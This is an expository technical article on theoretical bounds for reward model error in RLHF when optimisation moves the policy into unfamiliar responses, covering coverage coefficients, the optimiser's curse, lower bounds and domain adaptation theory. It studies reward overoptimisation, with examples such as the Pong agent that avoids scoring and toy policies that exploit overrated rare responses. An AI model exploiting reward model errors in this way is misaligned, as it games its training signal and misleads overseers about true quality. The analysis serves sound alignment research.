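# Bounding reward model error when the optimised policy visits unfamiliar states

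## Why does a guarantee from the training data stop holding?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system, usually a language model, towards behaviour that people recognise as good but cannot easily specify. Developers first fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses in place of people, to a limited set of human judgements. They then train the system to produce responses that score well. This changes what the system writes, so the reward model ends up scoring responses unlike the ones people judged. Its accuracy on the old responses may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

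*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an early example of this problem. In one test, the reward model learned only from judgements gathered at the start of training, and it captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### The pipeline

RLHF for language models usually has three steps, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, followed them.

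Developers start with a reference policy. A policy π gives the probability π(y|x) of each response y to a prompt x, and the reference policy π_ref is typically a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. For each prompt they sample two responses from it, and an annotator picks the better one. (In practice the responses often come from a mixture of several models, which changes little in the argument.)

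Next they fit the reward model to these choices. Annotators compare rather than grade because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

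When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 raises the better option's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The fitted reward model r̂ is the function, among those the chosen network can represent, that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Then comes optimisation. Starting from π_ref, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

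E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and β sets its strength. Two early papers on language models gave much the same reason for it. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the penalty keeps the policy from leaving the range where the reward model is valid; *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) likewise uses it to keep outputs close to what the reward model saw in training. So the people who built the pipeline already expected the reward model to fail elsewhere.

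### What comparisons reveal about reward

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding the same amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x changes no choice probability. This constant can differ between prompts, so comparisons within prompts give no information about whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another. Developers settle this by convention. In the summarisation paper, for instance, they shifted the scores so that the reference summaries in the dataset averaged zero.

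For choosing a policy this is harmless. Every policy answers the same prompts, so c(x) cancels when one compares the average reward of two policies. It does complicate any statement about how accurate the reward model is. Theoretical work usually states accuracy as the training error

ε² = E[(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²]

with the average taken over prompts and responses of the reference policy, and with r* for the true reward, the function that r̂ is meant to approximate. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, note that preference labels typically do not reveal this quantity directly. Nobody ever observes r*, only choices that depend on it.

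Centring both functions on each prompt removes the constants, but the scale remains a problem. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common extension in which an annotator's choices follow σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where β here stands for the annotator's reliability. Doubling every reward gap and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the estimated size of a reward difference depends on an assumption about how noisy annotators are. Developers can measure held-out accuracy, the share of fresh comparisons that r̂ orders as the annotator did, but a reward model can order pairs correctly while getting the size of the gaps badly wrong.

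### The assumption that fails

Held-out accuracy comes with a solid guarantee, even if no one understands how the network works internally. Suppose a developer tests a finished reward model on 10,000 independent comparisons that were not used in fitting it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, puts the measured accuracy within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. Learning theory gives similar results for error on the training data, with an extra allowance for how flexible the model is.

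But "the true figure" means accuracy on further comparisons from the same source, with the same distribution of prompts, responses from the same reference policy, and annotators from the same pool. Optimisation is meant to change the responses. After it does, the guarantee is still true for comparisons from the original source, but accuracy on those comparisons no longer matters much.

Statisticians call a milder version of this problem covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the relation between input and label stays fixed. In the usual setting the two input distributions are equal, and *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that without this equality, good performance on training data no longer guarantees good performance in use. In RLHF, the input is a prompt with its responses and the label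 is a human choice. Optimising the policy changes the responses while people's preferences stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the problem the alignment analogue of covariate shift, and notes that a policy may find styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the data.

### An optimiser chooses the new distribution

In RLHF, the reward model itself determines which responses the new policy favours, so responses can become more common because the reward model overrates them. This is a worse problem than the one a hospital faces when it adopts a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients. Its own patients may be older or sicker, but they did not come because the model was wrong about them. The same is true of prompts in RLHF, if users ask things that annotators never saw.

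The same problem arises in protein design, where an engineer fits a model to measured proteins, then searches for a new sequence with a higher predicted score than any of them. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift, in which the relation between input and label stays fixed but the new input distribution depends on the training data. Unlike in standard covariate shift, the training and test data are not independent, so the error on the designed sequences has an unknown and possibly complicated relationship to the error on the training set. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) also describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma, in which engineers don't know the new distribution until they have fitted the model, so they can't prepare the model for it in advance.

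Dependence becomes harmful when the search favours high scores. The reward model gives a response the score r̂ = r* + e, where r* is the true reward and e is the model's error, so maximising r̂ favours high e as well as high r*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If all options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of three estimates exceeds the true value by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of thirty by about 2, figures that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A language model chooses among vastly more than thirty responses, although their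 errors are far from independent.

A model can be highly accurate on its training data and still yield a policy whose predicted value is well above its real one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) make this point about policies that assign treatments to people in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed papers that report gains from such policies and examined the evidence they gave for those gains. Nineteen appealed to stability, for example by showing that the estimated gain held up across resampled data. The survey found that none of stability, accuracy, calibration or a separate evaluation model fitted to held-out data is enough to rule out spurious gains, even when the data come from a randomised trial. This setting is not RLHF, but the same objection applies to a second reward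 model trained on more responses from the same reference policy, because it can share the first one's mistakes.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a reward model can look accurate on the original data and still fail after optimisation. A prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true acceptability (weight 0.6) with a spurious feature (weight 0.4), and the rare third response has so much of the spurious feature that it gets the top score. Among typical responses, the reward model ranks the first above the second, and its scores correlate positively with acceptability. Average acceptability is 0.743 under the reference policy, but it falls to 0.4 under a policy that maximises the score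 with no penalty, because that policy always gives the third response. The error on that response therefore has a weight of 0.02 in ε² but a weight of 1 after optimisation.

### Measuring the move and the loss

Relating the reward model's error before optimisation to its error afterwards requires a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The basic quantity is the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is how many times more likely a response has become. The literature commonly uses two averages of this ratio.

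The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over responses that the optimised policy writes. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over responses that the reference policy writes. Both are zero when the two policies agree. Adding 1 to χ² gives the mean squared density ratio under the reference policy, the coverage coefficient C. (Tang and colleagues use the name for its square root.)

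KL divergence and χ² can give very different impressions of the same change in policy. Suppose that in the three-response example optimisation stops early, at a policy that gives the bad response half the time and splits the other half evenly between the other two. The bad response is now 25 times likelier. The KL divergence seems modest at 1.27 nats, but χ² is 11.8 because squaring lets one large ratio dominate the average. Both would be infinite if the optimised policy produced a response that the reference policy never does. Language models give every response some positive probability, so the ratios are always finite, but they can still be enormous.

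The quantity that ultimately matters is regret, the true reward of a comparison policy minus the true reward of the policy obtained. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the best possible policy as the comparison, while others use a weaker one. The half-optimised policy above has an average acceptability of 0.575, so its regret is 0.168 against the reference policy but 0.325 against a policy that always gives the best response. A bound on regret needs both ε² and a divergence.

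### Where the error comes from

It helps to ask why r̂ differs from r* in the first place, because the possible causes respond to different remedies.

The simplest reason is a shortage of labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) studies a finite list of responses, each with its own score to estimate. With infinitely many comparisons, the fitted scores converge to the true ones and the policy that maximises them loses nothing, but with finitely many, optimisation can raise the estimated reward while the true reward falls. For more general models, Chen and colleagues show that the error in the parameters shrinks like 1/√n in the number of comparisons n, so four times the labels halve it. Their result has a condition that matters for unfamiliar responses, which is that the differences within the compared pairs must together cover every direction that affects the reward. If both responses in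 every pair are in English, no number of such pairs will show how much annotators mind an answer in French.

A reward model is misspecified when no function in its class equals the true reward. Chen and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, as does much of the theory. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) drop that assumption in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They show that a misspecified model can only approximate the true reward, and that the best approximation on the reference policy's responses is generally not the best one on the optimised policy's. Even with unlimited labels from the reference policy, training finds the approximation that is best for the reference policy's responses, not the one needed for the optimised policy's.

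Suppose, as a toy example, that true reward depends only on length ℓ, in hundreds of words, as r* = 4ℓ − ℓ², which peaks at 200 words. The reward model is a straight line, fitted to responses from a reference policy whose lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 100 words. The least-squares line is r̂ = 3ℓ + 1/6. Its training error ε² is 1/180, a typical error of about 0.07 on rewards that run from 0 to 3, which most developers would be very happy with. But at 400 words the line gives a score of 12.2, while the true reward is 0. A million more labels from the same policy would not change the line. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, so how misspecified they are in practice is a hard empirical question.

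Finally, the labels may not express what people want. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. The basic Bradley-Terry model treats them as one person with one reward function, which can bias the fitted reward. Careless or hurried annotators may also prefer an answer that merely looks thorough. It is also not always clear whether r* should be an average over everybody, the view of some group, or something tailored to each user. These errors are present even on the reference policy's own responses, before any optimisation, and held-out accuracy cannot detect them because the held-out labels come from the same annotators. A theorem can include them in ε² by defining r* as what people really want, but the bound then depends on a value that the developer cannot estimate from the labels.

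## How large can the error become when the policy moves?

For any policy, the reward model's average score differs from the true average reward by at most √(C·ε²), where ε² is the training error and C is the coverage coefficient. The proof takes a few lines and applies to any kind of reward model, however developers trained it. But C can be huge, and in general no method can do much better.

### The change-of-measure bound

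Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) be the reward model's error on a response, and let w(x, y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the density ratio. For a single prompt, the average error under the optimised policy is

E_π[e] = Σ π(y|x) · e(x, y)

= Σ π_ref(y|x) · w(x, y) · e(x, y)

= E_ref[w · e]

and therefore

|E_π[e]| ≤ √E_ref[w²] · √E_ref[e²] = √(C·ε²)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π_ref(y|x) turns an average over the optimised policy's responses into a weighted average over the reference policy's responses, where ε² applies. This step is called a change of measure. The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The same argument holds when we also average over prompts. It requires only that the reference policy can produce every response the optimised policy can, and that C is finite.

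Because of the square root, a policy with four times the coverage coefficient has twice the worst-case error. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 requires ε² below 0.01/C. With C = 1,000, ε² must be below 0.00001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.003. Language models can easily reach coefficients of this size because the density ratio of a long response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If each of 500 tokens independently had a mean squared ratio of only 1.02, C would be about 20,000.

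The bound is looser than necessary because ε² includes per-prompt constants, which don't affect the choice of policy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes them by subtracting from r̂ and r* their averages over the reference policy's responses to each prompt. The centred error then averages zero under π_ref, so w − 1 can replace w in the derivation, and C − 1 replaces C. If the policy has not moved, the centred bound is zero, whereas the uncentred bound is still ε.

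### A reward model that ranks 99.8% of comparisons correctly

Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.999 and response B with probability 0.001. A has a true reward of 0.5, which the reward model predicts exactly. B has a true reward of 0, but the reward model predicts 1.

The training error is only ε² = 0.999 · 0² + 0.001 · 1² = 0.001. Two responses drawn at random differ only 0.2% of the time, so the reward model ranks about 99.8% of comparisons correctly. Nearly all of these are ties between A and itself, but the figures stay the same if A stands for a large family of ordinary responses, half worth 0.3 and half worth 0.7, all of which the reward model scores perfectly. In a held-out test of 10,000 comparisons, the reward model would get about 20 wrong.

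The policy that maximises r̂ always gives B. B's predicted reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so the actual error is 1. The density ratio is 1,000 on B and 0 on everything else, so C = 0.001 · 1,000² = 1,000. The bound is therefore √(1,000 · 0.001) = 1, which equals the actual error. They are equal because the density ratio and the error are both zero on every response except B, which makes them proportional, and Cauchy-Schwarz is an equality when its two factors are proportional.

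Making B rarer doesn't help. If the reference policy gave B a tenth as often, ε² would be ten times smaller and C ten times larger, and the error would still be 1.

The bound is much looser if optimisation stops early. The table shows policies that give B with different probabilities and otherwise behave like the reference policy.

| Probability of B | C | Bound √(C·ε²) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
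| 0.1% (reference policy) | 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 0.033 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 0.104 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 250 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

When the policy moves only slightly, the bound is several times the actual error, but it is nearly exact once B makes up a tenth of responses.

### Other ways to bound the same error

If no response is more than M times as likely under π as under π_ref, the average absolute error under π is at most M times the average absolute error under π_ref. In the two-response example, M is 1,000 and the average absolute error under π_ref is 0.001, so this bound also gives 1. The bound requires a cap on the density ratio of every response, however rare. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, expect the largest ratio to be far greater than C in general, although it is useful for analysing best-of-n selection.

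The two bounds can differ by a factor of thousands. For example, a policy might match the reference policy except that it gives one response with a probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in a billion. The largest ratio is then 10,000, while C is only 1.1. If the error is 0.1 on every response, the largest ratio gives a bound of 1,000 and C gives a bound of 0.105, compared with an actual error of 0.1.

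Total variation distance gives a bound without density ratios. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the reward model's errors all lie in a range of width D, the average error differs between the two policies by at most D times this distance. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) proves an inequality of this form for a policy's average reward when test conditions differ from training conditions, and notes that it is sharp. It also notes that the inequality does not bound regret, because a policy that is wrong everywhere can have the same average reward under both conditions.

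This bound holds even if the reference policy never produces some of the new responses, in which case C is infinite. The price is that it makes little use of the reward model's accuracy. In the two-response example the distance is 0.999, the errors lie between 0 and 1, and the average error starts at 0.001, so the bound is again 1. But once a policy has moved a long way the distance is close to 1, and the bound then amounts to little more than the range of the errors. An improvement in ε² barely changes it. (Bounds based on KL divergence need some assumption about how common large errors are.)

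None of this would be necessary if a developer knew that the reward model was never wrong by more than, say, 0.05 on any response, because the average error could then never exceed 0.05 under any policy. But labels from the reference policy can't establish this for responses that the policy almost never gives. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which studies overoptimisation in RLHF and in simulations of traffic, pandemics and insulin dosing, rejects the assumption because in many realistic cases the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

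### From error to regret

An inflated score is harmless if the policy behind it is still the best available, so the bound on error still has to be turned into a bound on regret. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) for its average score from the reward model. For a comparison policy π_c and an optimised policy π,

J(π_c) − J(π) = [J(π_c) − Ĵ(π_c)] + [Ĵ(π_c) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)]

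If π maximises the score, the middle bracket is zero or negative. Regret is then at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the comparison policy plus the amount by which it overrates the optimised policy. In the two-response example, with "always give A" as the comparison, the brackets are 0, −0.5 and 1, so the regret is 0.5.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) uses the same split for reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. It calls the error at the best policy intrinsic uncertainty and shows that no method can eliminate it. The error at the learned policy, which it calls spurious correlation, can cause large losses even in a problem with one state and a few actions.

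Applying the change-of-measure bound to each error gives

regret ≤ √(C(π_c)·ε²) + √(C(π)·ε²)

A developer can choose the comparison policy, and so control its coefficient C, before collecting any labels. If the comparison policy is the reference policy, C is 1. A more ambitious choice is a policy that draws only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses to each prompt. Its density ratio is 10 on that tenth and 0 on the rest, so C is 10 and the error at the comparison policy is at most about 3.2ε. That may be acceptable, and if it isn't, better labels on the reference policy's responses will lower it.

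Nobody can do the same for the optimised policy, because it depends on the fitted reward model. A bound set beforehand has to cover every policy the optimisation might produce. Lee and colleagues define a coefficient for this when the policy always gives the top-scoring response. For each prompt, they take the rarest response that any function in the reward model's class would rank first, and compute the reciprocal of its probability under π_ref. They then average over prompts. In the two-response example, the result is 1,000 if even one function in the class prefers B. For a language model and a flexible class of functions, the rarest such response could have a probability with hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. They also prove that choosing the policy pessimistically replaces this coefficient with that of the best policy, provided π_ref is known and there is a usable upper limit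 on the reward model's error.

### Prompt shift, policy shift and what stays hidden

So far the prompts have stayed the same, but Tang and colleagues also allow them to differ between labelling and use. Their reward-shift lemma applies the change-of-measure bound to the whole RLHF objective, including the KL penalty. The penalty is the same under r̂ and r*, so it cancels, and the two objectives again differ by at most √(C·ε²). C now compares the joint distribution of prompts and responses in use with the one annotators saw.

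They then show that C is at most the product of two coefficients. The prompt coefficient is the mean squared ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in labelling. The policy coefficient is the mean squared ratio of a response's density in use to its density in labelling, computed for the prompt where that mean is largest.

Suppose coding questions made up 10% of the labelled prompts but make up 50% of the prompts in use, with no other change in the mix. The prompt coefficient is 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9, or about 2.8. If the policy coefficient is 4, then C is at most the product of the two, about 11, and the worst-case error is 3.3ε, compared with 2ε if the prompts were unchanged. A developer can reduce the prompt coefficient by labelling more coding questions, but this doesn't change the policy coefficient. The product can be much larger than C, because a single unusual prompt determines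 the policy coefficient, even if nobody asks it again.

Their full theorem concerns a developer who runs a policy on n prompts, draws K responses to each, and computes the average score minus the KL penalty. In practice the penalty uses log density ratios clipped to lie between −τ and τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the result differs from the true objective by at most

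(1 + 2βτ) · (√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nK)) + √(C·ε²) + β · (average amount clipped)

With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 5 and 95% confidence, the sampling error at the start is 0.033. It rises only to about 0.05 if the developer uses the same prompts to choose among 100 saved versions of the policy. The developer can estimate the clipping term because both policies' probabilities are known.

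The middle term is the problem because more prompts don't reduce it and the developer doesn't know ε². Tang and colleagues recommend labelling data from closer to the current policy, but they don't derive a rule for how many labels are enough.

Even C is hard to measure. It equals the average density ratio over the optimised policy's responses, so sampling can in principle estimate it, but a very rare response may dominate the average. A response whose probability rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶ adds 1,000 to C, and a sample of 10,000 responses has only a 1% chance of including it, so a low estimate doesn't prove that C is low. When rewards are bounded, such a response is almost harmless because the policy hardly ever gives it, so a high C may come from responses that barely matter.

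### Why no algorithm can do much better

In the two-response example, a cautious algorithm could avoid B because it is so rare. That would be a mistake if the reward model's score for B happened to be accurate.

Suppose the algorithm receives r̂, π_ref and the bound ε² ≤ 0.001, and gives B with probability q. If B is worth 0, the regret against always giving A is 0.5q. If B is worth 1, as the reward model predicts, the regret against always giving B is 0.5(1 − q). Both cases are consistent with the algorithm's inputs, and for any q, the regret is at least 0.25 in one of them.

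Huang and colleagues prove a general version. Take any prompt, any reference policy and any algorithm, and pick a number C of at least 16 that is no larger than the greatest coverage coefficient any policy can have. There is then a true reward, a reward model with the stated training error, and a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C, such that the algorithm's regret is at least

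¼ · √(C·ε²)

For the two-response example with C = 1,000, this comes to 0.25, the same figure as above.

The proof uses a reward model that scores every response 0, which gives the algorithm no information. After the algorithm chooses a policy, an imaginary opponent picks the true reward. If the policy has moved far from π_ref, the opponent makes the responses it moved towards bad, so that staying at π_ref would have been better. If the policy has stayed close, the opponent makes some distant policy good. In each case the opponent puts the error where the two policies differ most relative to π_ref, because that does the most harm for a fixed ε².

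The C in this lower bound is the comparison policy's coefficient. Simply maximising r̂ can lead to far higher regret, because that regret also depends on the coefficient of the policy the optimiser ends up with. Huang and colleagues show that a pessimistic algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so its guarantee can't be improved by more than that factor.

The result needs to be applied with caution for two reasons. The opponent may choose any error function that satisfies the limit on ε², whereas a real reward model belongs to a restricted class, and domain adaptation bounds use that restriction. The opponent may also choose a true reward of any real value, while practical reward scales often have limits.

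Lee and colleagues deal with the second point. In their lower bound all rewards stay between 0 and a fixed maximum R, and the learner sees N noisy rewards instead of a finished reward model. The true reward lies outside the learner's class of functions F, and ε² is the squared error of the best function in the class. For any learner there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

(1/48) · (√(C·ε²) + R·√(C·log₂|F|/N))

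More labels shrink the part that contains N but don't change √(C·ε²). However, the difficult problem changes with N and may involve more prompts as N grows, so the theorem doesn't show that regret would persist in one fixed problem with unlimited labels. The misspecification part is also small, only about 0.004 with C = 1,000, R = 1 and the largest ε² that the theorem allows. The theorem is therefore much more informative about how regret grows with C than about how large it will be in practice.

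### What the worst case leaves out

Cauchy-Schwarz treats the error as if it lined up perfectly with the policy's movement. Without that assumption, the change in average error when the policy moves is exactly

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = ρ · √(C − 1) · s

where s is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy and ρ is the correlation between the error and the density ratio. If the policy moves for reasons unrelated to the error, ρ is close to zero and the average error hardly changes, even if C is large.

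Optimisation tends to make ρ positive, since overrated responses gain probability. The size of ρ depends on how error contributes to the reward model's scores. When the policy has moved only a little, the density ratio increases roughly linearly with r̂. If errors are unrelated to true reward and make up 1% of the variance of r̂, then ρ is about 0.1, and the change in error is about a tenth of the worst case. With stronger optimisation, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. If large errors are common among those, as in the two-response example, ρ can approach 1.

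Errors lower down the ranking count towards ε² even when they don't affect which answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to a small language model's answers to one school maths problem. For the best of the four, no wrong answer scored as high as the top correct answers, so choosing the highest-scoring answer would be safe no matter how many answers one drew. Huang and colleagues accept that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

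*Correlated Proxies* takes account of how much of the reward model's variation reflects the true reward. Let r be the correlation between r̂ and r* on the reference policy's behaviour, and suppose it is positive. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference policy, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (predicted gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1)))

Only the part of r̂ that is uncorrelated with r* enters the penalty. With a correlation of 0.9 and C = 2, any predicted gain above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement over the reference policy. The formula doesn't depend on the scale of r̂, but estimating the correlation r requires some access to the true reward. For every correlation between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a problem in which the right-hand side is never positive, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement even though some policy improves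 both rewards. It also constructs one in which maximising the right-hand side gives the best policy under the true reward.

A high correlation between r̂ and r* is not enough by itself to keep the error small. The correlation is 0.99 in the version of the two-response example where ordinary responses are worth 0.3 and 0.7. A policy that always gives B has a predicted gain of 2.5 standard deviations, but C − 1 is 999, so the penalty is 5.0. Under the theorem, the true reward could therefore fall by as much as 2.51 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 2.49.

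## What do domain adaptation bounds add?

Density-ratio bounds allow the reward model's error to be any function, but a reward model comes from a limited class of functions. Domain adaptation theory studies models trained on labelled data from one distribution and applied to data from another, usually unlabelled. Its bounds take the limited function class into account, so they can stay small even where density ratios are infinite. However, they contain a term that nobody can measure without labels for the new policy's data.

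### An infinite density ratio with a small error

Suppose the true reward is w·ℓ, where ℓ is a response's length in hundreds of words, and the reward model is ŵ·ℓ. The reference policy's response lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, and the optimised policy always writes 900 words. The reference policy never writes responses that long, so C is infinite and the change-of-measure bound gives no information.

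The error on a response of length ℓ is (ŵ − w)·ℓ. Its root mean square on the training lengths is 2.08·|ŵ − w|, and its size at 900 words is 9·|ŵ − w|. For any pair of slopes, the error at 900 words is therefore about 4.3 times as large as the root mean square training error, so a training error of 0.05 becomes about 0.22.

No annotator ever saw a 900-word answer. The guarantee comes entirely from the assumption that true reward is proportional to length.

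### The bound and its proof

The best-known general result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers, functions that answer yes or no. A reward model acts as a classifier when its scores decide which of two responses is better. Let the source distribution S consist of prompts with pairs of responses from the reference policy, and the target distribution T of prompts with pairs from the optimised policy. A function's error is the share of pairs it orders wrongly. Then every function h in the class H satisfies

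error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The source error is one minus held-out accuracy, so a developer can measure it directly, unlike ε².

The HΔH-divergence compares how often two functions in the class disagree:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

If two reward models in the class disagree on 2% of the reference policy's pairs but on 40% of the optimised policy's, half the HΔH-divergence is at least 0.38. Half the divergence can never exceed the total variation distance, because the divergence covers only sets of inputs on which two members of the class disagree, while total variation covers every possible set.

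The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single function in the class achieves on the two distributions together:

λ = min over h in H of [error_S(h) + error_T(h)]

Call the function that achieves it h*. The proof rests on a triangle inequality: if h orders a pair wrongly, then either h* orders it wrongly too or h and h* disagree. Writing error(h, h*) for the rate of disagreement,

error_T(h) ≤ error_T(h*) + error_T(h, h*)

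≤ error_T(h*) + error_S(h, h*) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T)

≤ error_T(h*) + error_S(h) + error_S(h*) + ½·d_HΔH(S, T)

and the two errors of h* add up to λ. The second line moves from the new policy to the old one. It involves only disagreement between two functions, which is why the divergence needs no labels.

### Real-valued rewards

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to real-valued predictions. Their discrepancy replaces the rate of disagreement with an average loss L:

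disc(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_S[L(h, h′)] − E_T[L(h, h′)]|

For yes-or-no predictions this is half the HΔH-divergence. Their bound requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Absolute error qualifies, but squared error does not, because the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than the sum of the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. This matters little, since the average absolute error is at most ε. When the inputs are single responses, a bound on the average absolute error under the optimised policy also limits how much the reward model inflates that policy's average score.

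Their bound also replaces λ with terms that are often smaller. Suppose the same function is best on both distributions and misorders 20% of pairs on each, perhaps because annotators disagree. If training finds this function and the divergence is zero, the target error is 20%. Ben-David and colleagues' bound includes the 20% three times and gives 60%, which is worse than a coin flip. Mansour and colleagues' bound gives 20%.

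Even so, the discrepancy gives a loose bound in the length example. If the class allows slopes from 0 to 0.2, two functions can differ by 0.4 on average over the training lengths and by 1.8 at 900 words. The discrepancy is therefore 1.4, far above the actual error of about 0.22. It is this large because the maximum is taken over every pair of slopes, including slopes that the labels have already ruled out. We can instead compare r̂ only with functions whose average absolute difference from it on the training lengths is at most 0.05. Their slopes differ from that of r̂ by at most 0.025, so the discrepancy falls to 0.175, and adding the source error of 0.05 gives 0.225. This restriction works only if a function that fits the old labels well also fits the new ones.

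### Estimating the divergence without labels

To estimate the divergence, a developer can collect equal numbers of outputs from the two policies and train a classifier to tell which policy each came from. If the best such classifier has accuracy a, half the divergence is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives 0, 60% gives 0.2, and 100% gives 1. This method suits reward models because sampling from a policy costs far less than paying annotators.

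In theory, the classifier must be one that flags the inputs on which some pair of reward models disagrees. Suppose again that reward models can only multiply length by a non-zero slope, and let the optimised policy's answers vary between 850 and 950 words. Each reward model then always prefers the longer answer or always prefers the shorter one. Any two reward models therefore disagree on all pairs of unequal length or on none, under both policies, so the HΔH-divergence is zero. A general-purpose classifier would separate the two policies' answers perfectly, giving a half-divergence of 1.

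A richer class of reward models makes λ smaller but the divergence larger. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a linear and a non-linear classifier on two mixed-together samples. The linear classifier can't separate them but the non-linear one does so fairly well, so the same shift has two quite different divergences. A reward model built on a large language model belongs to a rich class, which can probably represent pairs of functions that agree on nearly all the old outputs but disagree on many of the new ones. If half the divergence reaches 1, the bound is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%.

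Sampling error is another obstacle. With m samples from each policy and a class of VC dimension d (a measure of how flexible a class is), Ben-David and colleagues add

4·√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

for a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. A linear reward over 1,000 features has d = 1,000. At 95% confidence, a million samples from each policy leave an allowance of 0.68, and a hundred million leave 0.08. Finding the best classifier is also computationally intractable for most useful classes. Developers have to settle for a good one, and within the required class a merely good classifier makes the divergence look smaller than it is.

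### The term that needs labels

If true reward in the length example instead stops rising at 300 words, the reward model with w = 0.1 still fits every training response perfectly. At 900 words it predicts 0.9 while the true reward is 0.3, so the prediction is 0.6 too high. The source error is still zero and the discrepancy is unchanged, so λ is the only term in the bound that has changed.

λ was zero when the true reward was a straight line. Now the best compromise has a slope of 1/30, which is right at 900 words but wrong by 0.13 on average over the training lengths, so λ = 0.13. The failure is larger than λ because any difference between two slopes changes the predicted reward 4.5 times as much at 900 words as it does on average in training, and 4.5 · 0.133 = 0.6. Restricting the discrepancy to slopes that fit the labels would have hidden the problem, because those labels rule out the slope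 of 1/30.

A developer can't compute λ without labels on the new policy's outputs. With those labels, there would be little need for λ, because 1,000 independent comparisons would put the target error within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Many other bounds have a similar problem, and 16 of the 24 groups of bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate contain a term that cannot be estimated.

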